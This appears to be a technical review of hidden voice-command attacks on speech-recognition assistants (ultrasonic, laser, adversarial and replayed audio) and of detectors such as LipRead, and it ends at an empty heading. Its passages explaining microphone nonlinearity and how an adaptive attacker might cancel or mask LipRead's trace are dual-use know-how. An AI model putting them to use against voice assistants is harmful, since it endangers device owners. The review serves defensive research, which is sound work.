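# Detecting hidden voice commands sent to speech-recognition systems

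## How hidden voice commands reach a speech recogniser

A hidden voice command is an instruction that a voice assistant carries out but that people nearby either do not hear or do not recognise as speech. Assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant depend on a speech recogniser, a machine-learning system that turns recorded sound into text or commands. Researchers have sent commands by ultrasound and laser beam, distorted them into noise, and embedded them in songs. What an attacker gains depends on what the assistant controls. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used inaudible sound to make phones place video calls and switch to airplane mode. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) showed that commands sent by light could unlock front doors and open garages.

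Detecting a hidden command means telling it apart from one that a person has just spoken. The evidence for the threat comes mostly from laboratories. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) wrote that they knew of no openly reported use of ultrasound, light or radio injection outside the laboratory.

### From the air to a command

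Phones and smart speakers mostly use MEMS microphones, which have mechanical parts etched onto a chip. A thin membrane behind a small hole in the case flexes with the air pressure. The membrane and a fixed plate behind it form a capacitor, so each movement changes the capacitance. A small circuit turns that change into a voltage, which an amplifier then increases.

The signal then passes through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, put the filter's usual cut-off at about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. The digitiser then measures the filtered voltage, typically 44,100 or 48,000 times a second. Samples can represent only frequencies up to half the sampling rate, which here is 22.05 or 24 kHz. In theory, then, no ultrasound should reach the software.

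*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) describes how a typical recogniser processes the samples. The recogniser finds the stretches that contain speech, filters them again and cuts them into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. For each frame it computes features, a short list of numbers summarising how the sound energy spreads over the frequencies, weighted roughly as the human ear weights them. A neural network turns the features into probabilities for each possible character. A decoder then searches for the most likely words, so that a raw string such as "ll-ok-kk" becomes "lock". The assistant looks up the action for that text and performs it.

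An assistant normally acts on a command only after the user wakes it with a button or a phrase. Some assistants accept the phrase from anyone. Siri compares it with the owner's voice, but in 2017 that check was loose. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, then played "Hey Siri" in 89 other synthetic voices, and 35 of them woke the phone. Once awake, the recogniser accepted commands in any voice.

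### Where each attack enters

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen define out-of-band injection as the use of a signal outside the range or physical medium that a sensor is meant to measure, so that the digital reading no longer matches the real quantity. Ultrasound, laser light and electromagnetic waves aimed at a microphone all fit this definition. Audible sound does not, because microphones are designed to record it. This distinction matters for detection because an out-of-band signal relies on a hardware flaw that may leave a mark on the recording. An audible attack passes through the microphone circuit as any other sound would, so a defender has to look for it elsewhere.

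A command hidden in ultrasound enters through the microphone and amplifier, where a hardware imperfection called nonlinearity produces a copy of it at ordinary speech frequencies. The low-pass filter that follows removes the ultrasound but keeps the copy, so the recogniser receives what looks like a normal recording. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) gives the usual range of these inaudible commands as 16 to 40 kHz. Children can hear tones between 18 and 20 kHz, however, so Zhang and colleagues stayed above 20 kHz.

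**Laser light and electromagnetic waves** also enter at the hardware. Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser at the microphone's opening and varied its brightness in step with a recorded command. The light rapidly heats the air and the parts inside the microphone, which produces much the same electrical signal as a sound wave would. They controlled devices through closed windows and at up to 110 metres, the longest distance they could safely test, but the attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone. In electromagnetic injection, a cable or circuit track acts as an unintended aerial. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that put voice commands into smartphones through their headphone cables, and *SUAD* (2025) cites studies that extend the method to smart speakers and wireless chargers. Electromagnetic injection needs no sound in the room, so Ning and colleagues concede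 that their acoustic shield does not stop it.

**Obfuscated commands** are audible, but the attacker distorts them until people hear noise while the recogniser still detects words. This works because feature extraction keeps only part of the information in a sound, so two recordings can sound quite different to a person and still produce similar features. Abdullah and colleagues note that many recognisers compute similar features, so these attacks depend less on the details of any one neural network. However, people notice an odd noise, and *BarrierBypass* (2023) cites a survey whose experiments found that most published attacks of this kind fail against real systems.

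**Adversarial audio** acts on the recogniser's neural network. The attacker takes an ordinary sound x, such as a song, and computes a small change δ so that people still hear x but the recogniser transcribes x + δ as the attacker's chosen command. CommanderSong, published in 2018, did this with music. An altered file that works when software feeds it straight to the recogniser may fail when a loudspeaker plays it across a room, or when it is used on a different recogniser. In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues found that adversarial audio computed from a model's gradients, the mathematical slopes also used in training, almost never worked on another model, even one trained separately on the same data with the same settings. Audio computed in other ways has worked on other models more often. Ning and colleagues reproduced five published attacks on commercial phones and speakers, and the success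 rates they quote for these attacks range from 64.7% at half a metre to 90% at two metres.

**Replayed or synthetic speech** works without any flaw in the microphone or the model. Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, distinguish recordings of the user, speech synthesised from text, and speech converted from another person's voice into the user's. *BarrierBypass* calls replay the most accessible kind of spoofing because it takes only a recorder and a loudspeaker, and adds that attacks on smart speakers often don't need the victim's voice. Strictly, such a command is hidden only when nobody is in the room or when people take it for something else. It can even be broadcast openly, as in 2017, when a Burger King television advertisement asked Google a question about its hamburger and Google Home speakers in viewers'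 houses answered.

Names for these attacks vary between papers. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) uses "hidden command attack" and "dolphin attack" as separate categories. In this report, "hidden" also covers the ultrasonic commands used in dolphin attacks.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a constant. If s is the incoming signal and A₁ the gain, the output is A₁·s. Real components add smaller terms in s², s³ and higher powers. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in their own *Inaudible Voice Commands*, keep the first two terms, because the later coefficients are much smaller:

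output = A₁·s + A₂·s²

The A₁ term changes only the size of the signal. The A₂ term creates frequencies that were not in the air. Suppose that two inaudible tones arrive together, one at 38 kHz and one at 40 kHz:

s(t) = cos a + cos b, where a = 2π·38,000·t and b = 2π·40,000·t

Squaring gives cos²a + cos²b + 2·cos a·cos b. Two school identities, cos²x = ½ + ½·cos 2x and 2·cos a·cos b = cos(a + b) + cos(b − a), turn the products into separate tones:

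A₂·s² = A₂ + ½A₂·cos 2a + ½A₂·cos 2b + A₂·cos(a + b) + A₂·cos(b − a)

Reading off the frequencies, there is a constant, then tones at 76, 80 and 78 kHz, and last a tone at 40 − 38 = 2 kHz. The low-pass filter removes the three high tones, along with the original 38 and 40 kHz tones in the A₁ term. What reaches the digitiser is

A₂ + A₂·cos(2π·2,000·t)

The recording therefore contains a clearly audible 2 kHz tone that nobody played. Song and Mittal give another example, in which tones at 25 and 30 kHz produce a 5 kHz tone.

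A spoken command works the same way. Let v(t) be its waveform and f the frequency of the carrier, the high tone that transports it. The transmitted signal consists of the carrier plus the carrier multiplied by the voice:

s(t) = cos(2πft) + v(t)·cos(2πft) = (1 + v)·cos(2πft)

Its square is (1 + v)²·(½ + ½·cos(4πft)). The filter removes the part at twice the carrier frequency, and the A₁ term goes too, because it stays up near the carrier. That leaves

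(A₂/2)·(1 + 2v + v²)

The 1 is a constant offset in the voltage and carries no sound. The 2v is an undistorted copy of the command at speech frequencies, which the recogniser transcribes. The v² is the voice multiplied by itself. It is usually weak. If v is 0.2, then 2v is 0.4 and v² is only 0.04. Most of v² falls on the same frequencies as the speech and has little effect on the transcript. Some of it falls below 50 Hz, where a human voice has almost no energy, and Roy and colleagues' detector, LipRead, relies on this low-frequency part.

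The square law is an approximation. When Zhang and colleagues sent a single 400 Hz tone on an ultrasonic carrier to a Nexus 7 tablet, the recording also contained tones at 800 and 1,200 Hz. The v² term accounts for the 800 Hz tone, but the 1,200 Hz tone must come from something the two-term formula leaves out. At some carrier frequencies, these extra tones were stronger than the 400 Hz tone, and the recogniser could not interpret commands sent on those carriers.

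Loudness also matters, because doubling the input quadruples the squared term. Faint ultrasound produces no usable signal, which is why microphones work well in everyday surroundings. Loudspeakers have the same imperfection as microphones, so if an attacker turns up the power too far, the transmitter begins to produce the command audibly in the room. This limited the first attacks to short range. Roy and colleagues reached 25 feet (7.6 metres) in 2018 with a different transmitter, but their attack failed when doors and windows were closed.

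Researchers do not quite agree on which component creates the low-frequency copy. Ning and colleagues point to the preamplifier, while Song and Mittal point to the membrane assembly and the amplifier together. Zhang and colleagues measured the signal coming out of the microphone, before the separate preamplifier, and already found the shifted tone in two types of microphone. In all three accounts, the copy exists before the signal reaches the low-pass filter, which lets it through because it is an ordinary low-frequency voltage.

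### What DolphinAttack showed in 2017

Zhang and colleagues tried ultrasonic commands on 16 device models running 7 recognition systems. The devices included iPhones, Android phones, a laptop, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. They counted a trial as a success only if the recogniser got every word right, and the attack worked on nearly all the devices.

The maximum distances ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres, but the longest was for recognising a command and the shortest was for activating the assistant. An iPhone 4s with Siri already open recognised a command from 175 centimetres away. The wake phrase activated an iPhone 6 Plus from at most 2 centimetres away, and that phone recognised no commands after activation.

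The maximum distance at which a command worked depended heavily on the hardware. With Siri as the recogniser, it was 175 centimetres on the iPhone 4s, 7.5 on the 5s, 4 on the 6s and 18 on the 7 Plus. Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in microphones, amplifiers and filters. However, the phones ran different versions of iOS and the tests did not always use the same microphone position, so hardware may not explain all of the variation. Two phones of the same model, the iPhone SE, had much closer results, at 30 and 21 centimetres. The recogniser also had some influence. On one of those phones, the maximum distance was 16 centimetres with voice search in Chrome and 30 with Siri. This variation complicates detection, because the distortion that reveals an attack on one phone may look different on another.

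Background noise lowered the success rate of hidden commands. On an Apple Watch, "turn on airplane mode" worked in every trial at office noise levels, in 80% of trials at café levels and in 30% at street levels. The shorter "Hey Siri" still worked in 90% of trials at street noise levels.

Song and Mittal independently reached similar results in the same year, succeeding in 50 of 50 attempts on an Android phone at 3 metres and 40 of 50 on an Echo at 2 metres. Manufacturers have not fixed the vulnerability since. In 2025 Ning and colleagues reproduced DolphinAttack and two other ultrasonic attacks, and they list all nine of their test devices as susceptible, including the iPhone 16 Pro, the Pixel 8 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot. They cite a range of 19.8 metres for DolphinAttack, from a study that followed the original.

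### Measuring a detector

Liu and colleagues distinguish detection, which flags a suspect recording, from complete defence, which also makes the attack ineffective. Detectors usually score each recording and block it if the score passes a threshold. The invented counts below describe a detector that receives 100 attacks and 900 genuine commands.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
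| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine commands | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector blocks, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false acceptance rate is the share of attacks it lets through, here 10%. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine commands it blocks, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of blocked recordings that were attacks, here 90 of 108, or about 83%.

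Precision depends on the number of attacks in the test. If the same detector met only 10 attacks alongside the 900 genuine commands, it would block 9 attacks and, as before, 18 genuine commands, so its precision would drop to 9 in 27, or 33%. Laboratory tests often use about as many attacks as genuine commands. In a home, where nearly every command is genuine, a much larger proportion of the same detector's alarms would be false.

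These figures all come from one threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine commands. If it blocks 95 of the 100 attacks and 45 of the 900 genuine commands, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 5%, and this shared value is the equal error rate. The area under the curve (AUC) covers every possible threshold. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of genuine commands blocked at each threshold. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine command.

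Papers also differ in which recordings they label positive. Roy and colleagues count attacks as positive and report 97% precision and 98% recall in detecting them. In a small trial of a classifier, Zhang and colleagues labelled the genuine recordings as positive, so their "true positive rate" is the share of genuine commands accepted.

These numbers mean little without knowing what the attacker knew. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it. The terms "white-box" (full knowledge of the system) and "black-box" (none) usually describe knowledge of the recogniser, which is separate from knowledge of the defence. Somebody with no access to Alexa's neural network can still read a published paper on how to detect ultrasound. Roy and colleagues assume that the attacker has done so and will try to erase the evidence, so they look only for traces that the attacker cannot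 remove or mask. Many evaluations instead replay a fixed set of known attacks, and high recall on those does not show whether the defence would detect an adaptive attack. Ning and colleagues' shield blocked every ultrasonic attack in their tests at the longer ranges, but they acknowledge that its fixed frequency bands would not stop an attacker who hops between frequencies.

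## How LipRead finds traces of microphone nonlinearity

LipRead is a program that determines from a recording alone whether a voice command reached the microphone as ultrasound. Roy and colleagues published it in 2018 together with their long-range attack. They point out that an extra microphone for ultrasound would make detection easy, but existing phones and speakers do not have one, so they looked for a defence that needs only new software.

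In tests, Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser, understood ultrasonic and ordinary spoken commands about equally well, so the transcript doesn't reveal which kind it received. But a microphone that picks up an ultrasonic command v produces the signal (A₂/2)·(1 + 2v + v²), and the v² term distinguishes this signal from ordinary speech. LipRead searches for this term at the few frequencies where speech does not cover it up.

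### Why v² puts energy below 50 Hz

A vowel begins in the vocal folds, which open and close at a regular rate. This rate is the fundamental frequency, which people hear as pitch, and it lies above 50 Hz in human speech. The vowel also contains harmonics at two, three and more times the fundamental. Because a speaker's loudness and pitch change constantly, the fundamental and each harmonic spread over a narrow band, which Roy and colleagues take to be about 20 Hz wide.

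Squaring the voice signal produces the sum and difference of every pair of frequencies in it. If the fundamental is 150 Hz and the second harmonic is 300 Hz, their difference is 150 Hz and their sum is 450 Hz. The voice already has energy at both, so the speech hides most of v². But 145 and 155 Hz, both in the band around the fundamental, differ by only 10 Hz, as do 295 and 305 Hz in the next band and 445 and 455 Hz in the one after that. These differences all fall between 0 and 20 Hz and add up there. They fall in the same range for high and low voices because they depend on the width of the bands, not on the pitch.

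This low-frequency energy also keeps time with the voice. Write the fundamental as a₁·cos x, where the amplitude a₁ changes slowly. Its square is a₁²/2 + (a₁²/2)·cos 2x, and the first of these terms is slow. Each harmonic contributes a similar term, so

slow part of v² = ½·(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

This is the power of the voice at that moment. The recorder removes the constant part, leaving only the changes, which tend to be largest when the voice is loud. The fundamental is usually strong at the same moments, so the power below 20 Hz rises and falls roughly in step with the power of the fundamental.

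In a recording of ordinary speech, this range contains mainly background and hardware noise, and neither depends on what the speaker is doing.

### An example with a single tone

Let the "voice" be a steady hum at 150 Hz, v = 0.5·cos(ωt), with ω = 2π·150. Leaving out the common factor A₂/2, the wanted term 2v is cos(ωt), which has an amplitude of 1. The unwanted term is

v² = 0.25·cos²(ωt) = 0.125 + 0.125·cos(2ωt)

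It consists of a constant and a second harmonic at 300 Hz. The harmonic has one eighth of the amplitude of the wanted term, which makes it about 18 decibels weaker (20·log₁₀ 8 ≈ 18). If the recorder removes the constants, as Qian assumes in the student course report *Inaudible Voice Attack Cancellation* (2018), what remains is

cos(ωt) + 0.125·cos(2ωt)

At the top of each cycle, both terms are positive and their sum peaks at 1.125. Half a cycle later, the first term is −1 and the second is again +0.125, so the trough reaches only −0.875. The peaks are about 1.29 times as high as the troughs are deep. If someone had hummed the same note into the microphone, the peak height and trough depth would be equal.

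A steady hum leaves no trace below 50 Hz, because its slow part is a constant and the recorder removes it. Speech is never that steady. Let the amplitude of the hum swing between 0.25 and 0.75 five times a second:

v = (0.5 + 0.25·cos Ωt)·cos ωt, with Ω = 2π·5

The slow part of v² is half the square of the bracket:

½·(0.5 + 0.25·cos Ωt)² ≈ 0.141 + 0.125·cos Ωt + 0.016·cos 2Ωt

Without the constant, this is a 5 Hz tone of amplitude 0.125 and a much fainter one at 10 Hz. The wanted term 2v contains only 145, 150 and 155 Hz, as does a person's hum with the same changing loudness. The 5 Hz tone appears only when something has squared the voice on its way into the recording.

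### Simpler tests that failed

Roy and colleagues tried several simpler tests first. One was to solve the equation for the attacker's voice. If a recording has the form 1 + 2v̂ + v̂² for some signal v̂, the defender can compute v̂ and check whether the recogniser finds the same words in it. Unfortunately it always does. For an attack, v̂ is just a cleaner version of the command. A genuine recording g passes the test too, because the defender can write

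1 + 2g = (1 + v̂)², so v̂ = √(1 + 2g) − 1 ≈ g − g²/2

For small g this is almost g itself, and the words again match. The test cannot tell the two cases apart.

In experiments, measuring the energy below 50 Hz led to too many errors with household noise and with soft attacks. The v² term puts energy in that range and speech does not, but fans, air conditioners and wind do too. An attacker can also send the command more softly. Because v² shrinks faster than 2v as v gets smaller, the trace may then be lost in background noise while the words remain clear.

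Roy and colleagues also considered checking whether a sound came from several loudspeakers, since a long-range attack needs at least two to stay inaudible. Sound from loudspeakers in different places reaches a device's microphones at different points in its cycle, or phase, and from this they could estimate how far apart the sources were. The method worked whenever the loudspeakers were more than 2 cm apart, but they rejected it because a short-range attack needs only one loudspeaker and would go undetected. They also rejected comparing loudness between microphones, an idea that Zhang, Ji and colleagues developed in *EarArray* (2021). Roy and colleagues wanted evidence that is present however many loudspeakers the attacker uses and that a device with one microphone can find.

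### Three features and one boundary

LipRead again uses the power below 50 Hz, but combines it with two other measurements. In recordings of attacks, this power rises as the received voice gets louder, whereas in genuine recordings it stays flat.

The second feature tests whether the low-frequency power follows the voice. LipRead tracks the fundamental frequency through the command with standard audio software. At each moment, it measures the power within about 20 Hz of the fundamental and the power below 20 Hz. It then discards the moments when the fundamental is weaker than its average, because noise could easily hide the trace there, and joins up the rest. Finally, it computes the correlation coefficient between the two powers, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and near 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with four moments.

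| Moment | Power at the fundamental | Power below 20 Hz, attack | Power below 20 Hz, genuine command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.2 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.23 |

The correlation is almost exactly 1 for the attack and −0.07 for the genuine command. Real recordings are less clear-cut. A very short command has few moments to compare, so two unrelated series can line up by chance.

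The third feature is the skew of the waveform, the lopsidedness seen in the example. Much of v² falls on harmonics the voice already has, and v² is never negative, so it tends to push the strong parts of the waveform upwards. LipRead measures this by dividing the size of the highest peaks by the size of the deepest troughs, averaging over the top 10% of values to limit the effect of outliers. Roy and colleagues added this feature because the other two left some attacks too close to genuine commands. Skew does not separate them by much either, but the researchers found the three features together satisfactory.

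Each recording thus becomes a point with three coordinates: power p, correlation c and skew k. LipRead separates attacks from genuine commands with an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched by different amounts in different directions. If its axes line up with the three features, its equation is

((p − p₀)/a)² + ((c − c₀)/b)² + ((k − k₀)/d)² = 1

where p₀, c₀ and k₀ fix the centre and a, b and d the widths. Recordings on one side count as genuine and those on the other as attacks. An ellipsoid takes the features into account together, so a fairly high correlation may be acceptable at one level of low-frequency power and suspicious at another.

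To choose the ellipsoid, Roy and colleagues computed the false acceptance and false rejection rates for many candidates and took the one where the two rates met at their lowest point. They used this boundary for every device and speaker. They describe the classifier as needing no training, and an owner does not have to record anything, but they chose the boundary using error rates measured on recordings. They do not say whether they used different recordings for the final test. If they used the same ones, the published results are somewhat too favourable.

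How a device should respond to an alarm is a separate choice. The US patent *Causing a Voice Enabled Device to Defend Against Inaudible Signal Attacks* (Roy, Roy Choudhury and Al Hassanieh, 2022) describes a device that suppresses the action the suspect command would have triggered.

### The 2018 results

To evaluate LipRead, Roy and colleagues recorded 5 hours of genuine commands and 7 hours of commands sent by ultrasound. They used Samsung Galaxy S6 phones and separate microphone chips of types common in consumer devices. The attack commands were made from recordings of ten people. They ran the experiments in a laboratory where five people worked and in an open corridor.

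The LipRead paper gives slightly different results in different places. The 97% precision and 98% recall mentioned earlier come from its introduction and cover all the attacks. The evaluation summary gives 98% precision and 99% recall when the attacker does not try to hide the trace. The detailed results give an average of 99% for both measures in the same test.

A difference of one or two percentage points in precision and recall can greatly change how often LipRead blocks the owner's genuine commands. Suppose the commands divide in the same ratio as the hours, into 700 attacks and 500 genuine commands. With 99% precision and 99% recall, LipRead blocks 693 attacks and 7 genuine commands, or 1.4% of the genuine ones. With 97% precision and 98% recall, it blocks 686 attacks and about 21 genuine commands, or 4.2%. An owner who gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly blocked every three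 or four days at the first rate, and almost one a day at the second.

They also tested LipRead in noise. While a smartphone recorded attacks and genuine commands at 65 decibels, several loudspeakers played 130 household sounds at four levels, from 50 to 80 decibels. Recall stayed close to 100% throughout, meaning LipRead still caught nearly all the attacks. Precision fell slightly at the highest levels, where the noise was up to 15 decibels louder than the voice, because LipRead blocked more genuine commands.

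### What it takes to hide the trace

An attacker who knows how LipRead works will try to weaken the correlation between the low-frequency power and the voice. The obvious way is to add unrelated noise below 50 Hz, but this also raises the power, which LipRead measures too. Roy and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, because hiding the attack from one feature exposes it to the other.

A simple model shows how large the cost is. Suppose that the low-frequency power at each moment is T + W, where T follows the fundamental perfectly and W is independent noise. If σ_T and σ_W are the standard deviations of the two, which measure how much they fluctuate, the correlation with the fundamental is

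r = σ_T / √(σ_T² + σ_W²)

Without noise, r is 1. To reduce it to 0.5, the attacker needs σ_W to be √3 (about 1.7) times σ_T. Noise with constant power would not lower r, because adding a constant does not change a correlation. Since power cannot be negative, noise that fluctuates enough to halve r also raises the average power considerably.

The argument covers only signals that the attacker adds on top of the trace. A low-frequency sound equal to −v² would cancel the trace, reducing both the correlation and the power at no disadvantage to the attacker. Roy and colleagues answer that the cancelling sound and the ultrasound change differently between the loudspeaker and the microphone, so an attacker who does not know exactly how each changes cannot shape the cancelling sound precisely enough. Their answer is plausible for somebody aiming at a stranger's house from the street, but it depends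 on what the attacker knows, and Roy and colleagues simply assume in their threat model that he cannot measure these changes precisely.

The researchers tested the trade-off with 4,000 attempts to get both low correlation and low power. They injected random noise in 3,500 of them and used distortions designed for the purpose, such as altered phases and added low-frequency sound, in the other 500. They counted only signals that the voice assistant still obeyed. For comparison, people with various accents and speaking styles recorded 450 different words at various loudness levels. On a plot of correlation against power, the attacks and the genuine words formed two clusters, but some points were too close together for a reliable boundary.

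Because of this overlap, the trade-off between correlation and power was not enough for reliable detection even in their own data, so they added the skew as a third feature. They later tested the finished detector by injecting four kinds of noise, including bursts of low tones and noise shaped to fill in the quiet moments of the trace, and precision and recall hardly changed.

These results are good evidence that LipRead stops attackers who try signals at random, but weaker evidence that it stops patient ones. Seven in eight of the 4,000 attempts used random noise. An attacker with a copy of LipRead could instead adjust the signal after each try and keep the changes that brought it closer to the genuine cluster.

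Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof and that some attack may still get past LipRead. They tried to model mathematically how the squared voice correlates with the original, but the frequencies and phases of arbitrary voice commands and real-world noise were too hard to model. They give a sound reason why adding noise puts the attacker at a disadvantage, and many attempts to hide the trace failed, but this does not guarantee that every way of hiding it has a disadvantage.

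Later researchers have disputed that the trace is so hard to hide. In the EarArray paper, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by He and colleagues for the claim that an attacker can conceal all three features, but they give no figures. Both groups were proposing their own defences, so they had reason to stress the weaknesses of an earlier one. Even so, the claim challenges the assumption on which LipRead depends most.

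### Tests on other phones

Using the same boundary for every device works only if v² leaves a similar trace on each one, and later evidence suggests that it does not. Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that the skew distinguished attacks on a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4s or an iPhone SE. The Samsung is closely related to the phone that Roy and colleagues used for their recordings.

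Ning, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, rebuilt LipRead and ran 30 rounds of tests in a quiet laboratory. They report more than 90% success on the iPhone 12, iPhone 13, iPhone 13 Pro Max, Galaxy S7 and Huawei nova 7 SE, but below 63.3% on the iPhone 14 Pro, Redmi K50 Ultra, Pixel 2 and Pixel 3. They do not define success, but if it means the share of attacks that LipRead detected, LipRead missed more than a third of the attacks on each of the last four phones.

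Manufacturer alone does not explain the results, since LipRead did well on the iPhone 13 but badly on the iPhone 14 Pro. Age does not explain them either, since the Galaxy S7 is older than any of the four weak phones. The replication takes up only a few sentences in a paper about a new attack, and Ning and colleagues do not report false rejection rates or explain how they set the boundary. The evidence is limited, but it agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found.

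The earlier example suggests one way in which the skew could disappear. A microphone circuit or its software may delay some frequencies slightly more than others. If it delays the 300 Hz tone by a quarter of a cycle, the recording changes from cos(ωt) + 0.125·cos(2ωt) to

cos(ωt) + 0.125·sin(2ωt)

The peaks and troughs of this waveform are exactly equal, although the distortion is as strong as before. With a delay of half a cycle, the troughs become deeper than the peaks are high. None of the three research groups measured whether this happens in these phones, so it is only a possible explanation.

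The other two features have a more basic weakness, because they need the frequencies below 50 Hz to survive until LipRead receives the recording. A filter that removes low rumble would also remove the trace, as would compression that keeps only the main speech frequencies. An attack would then look much like a genuine command, with little low-frequency power and no reliable correlation. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ning and colleagues report a test on filtered or compressed audio. Until somebody runs one, LipRead is safest on the device itself, before any such processing.

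Researchers have since tested other detectors on a wider range of hardware. For example, Li, Ji and colleagues (2023) collected the test recordings for *Learning Normality is Enough* from 24 devices.

### What LipRead does not cover

LipRead works only on speech, because it relies on low-frequency power that follows the fundamental frequency. Ultrasound can also carry noise that jams a microphone, and noise has no fundamental frequency. Roy and colleagues say a better defence would find the true trace of nonlinearity in any signal, and leave this as an open problem. The review *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019) makes the same criticism.

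In *MicGuard*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe v² as weak enough to ignore and look instead for marks that laser and electromagnetic injection may also leave. *SUAD* also drops v² from its equations. Leaving it out is reasonable when describing what the recogniser receives, but a detector may still be able to find it, since LipRead searches where there is little speech to hide it.

Ning and colleagues object that detection-based defences disable the assistant once they find an attack, which disrupts ordinary use. An attacker who keeps transmitting could therefore stop the owner from using the assistant, even if no hidden command succeeds.

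LipRead's largest gap is in detecting attacks that use ordinary audible sound. Microphones respond almost linearly at speech frequencies, so an obfuscated command, an altered song or a replayed recording of the owner leaves no squared voice signal for LipRead to find. Loudspeakers add their own distortion, and *Smart Home Personal Assistants* describes a replay detector that uses it, but LipRead was not built to recognise it.

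In rare cases, Roy and colleagues also saw signs that the air was shifting strong ultrasound down to audible frequencies. The shifted signal would already be ordinary sound when it reached the microphone, and they left this problem for later work. LipRead probably also misses commands sent by laser, because the microphone's output follows the beam's brightness and the command can reach the recogniser without any squaring.

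## Classifiers trained on recordings, from DolphinAttack to NormDetect

Roy and colleagues derived LipRead's features from an equation for what a microphone does to ultrasound. Researchers can also build a detector without such an equation by recording genuine commands and attacks, describing each recording by a list of numbers, and having a program find a boundary between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues tried this in the DolphinAttack paper in 2017, a year before LipRead.

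### A test with 14 recordings

Zhang and colleagues noticed that a command recovered from ultrasound differed from an ordinary recording of the same command between 500 and 1,000 Hz, far above the range LipRead uses. To test whether a program could use such differences, they generated "Hey Siri" in 12 synthetic voices. They recorded each voice twice, once played as audible sound and once sent by ultrasound, and computed 15 features from each of the 24 recordings.

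A support vector machine was trained on five audible and five ultrasonic recordings. It treats each recording as a point in 15 dimensions and places the boundary between the two kinds as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. It then labelled the other 14 recordings, seven of each kind, correctly.

With 15 features and only 10 training recordings, a flat boundary that separates the two groups almost always exists, even if somebody assigns the labels at random. Only the 14 test recordings therefore count as evidence. Suppose that the classifier catches a share p of all attacks of this kind. If the recordings are independent, the probability of catching seven out of seven is p⁷. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

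p⁷ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/7) ≈ 0.59

The true detection rate could therefore be from 59% to 100%. The same interval applies to the seven genuine recordings, so the classifier could block four in ten genuine commands. To show with the same confidence that an error rate is below 1%, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to classify about 370 recordings in a row without an error.

Even this wide interval applies only to recordings like those in the test, which all contained one phrase in synthetic voices. Zhang and colleagues describe no variation in phone, distance or background noise. The two groups also reached the microphone in different ways, so the classifier might have separated them by loudness or hiss alone. The "genuine" commands were synthetic speech played through a loudspeaker, as in a replay attack, so a classifier trained to accept them can't be expected to stop such an attack.

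Zhang and colleagues presented the trial as a check that detection in software was feasible, and it is reasonable evidence for that. The same team later patented a machine-learning defence, *Method of defending against inaudible attacks on voice assistant* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which is assigned to Zhejiang University.

### Why the same classifier may fail on another phone

A phone's microphone and circuits alter both genuine commands and attacks, so a boundary fitted to recordings from one phone partly reflects that phone's hardware. For example, a hypothetical classifier might use a single feature, the share of a recording's power between 500 and 1,000 Hz. Its designer trains it on phone A and sets the boundary at 0.24, so that anything lower counts as an attack.

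| Phone | Genuine command | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.18 | Both correct |
| B | 0.22 | 0.13 | Genuine command blocked |
| C | 0.38 | 0.27 | Attack let through |

The attack lowers the share on every phone, so a separate boundary for each phone would work. The boundary set for phone A blocks everything on phone B and nothing on phone C.

Phones differ greatly in how they respond to ultrasound. In the DolphinAttack tests, Siri on an iPhone 4s recognised commands on carriers from 20 to 42 kHz, but an iPhone 5s responded only at a few single frequencies. The distortion also varies with the carrier frequency on a single device. On the Nexus 7 tablet, extra tones dominated the recording when the carrier was below 23 kHz, while the cleanest result came at 24.1 kHz. A classifier trained on attacks at one carrier frequency might not recognise an attack at another.

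Differences between devices also affect attacks. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tuned an ultrasonic signal to the response of a Mix 2s phone, then sent it to other devices. It fooled the recogniser in 94.2% of trials on a Pixel 3a XL and 83.3% on a Reno5 Pro, but in only 50.8% on a ReSpeaker microphone array and 31.7% on an iPhone 14 Pro. The same signal thus produced recordings different enough to change the recogniser's output, and a classifier using those recordings faces the same variation.

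Some devices also filter out sound that a detector may need. According to *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), a Redmi Note 12 preserved sound near the upper limit of hearing, but an iPhone 14 Pro and a Hikvision device filtered it out. Of the three, a detector that compares a command with the high-frequency signal that carried it could therefore work only on the Redmi.

To remedy this by collecting attack recordings from every device, researchers would need many recordings per device, at different carrier frequencies, power levels and distances. Zhang and colleagues found even their own measurements laborious. The Apple Watch and the Amazon Echo could not run sound-analysis software, so they had to play back calls and command logs and measure the sound on a second device. In the MicGuard paper, Liu and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect attack samples that cover every combination of victim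 device and attack.

### Training without attacks

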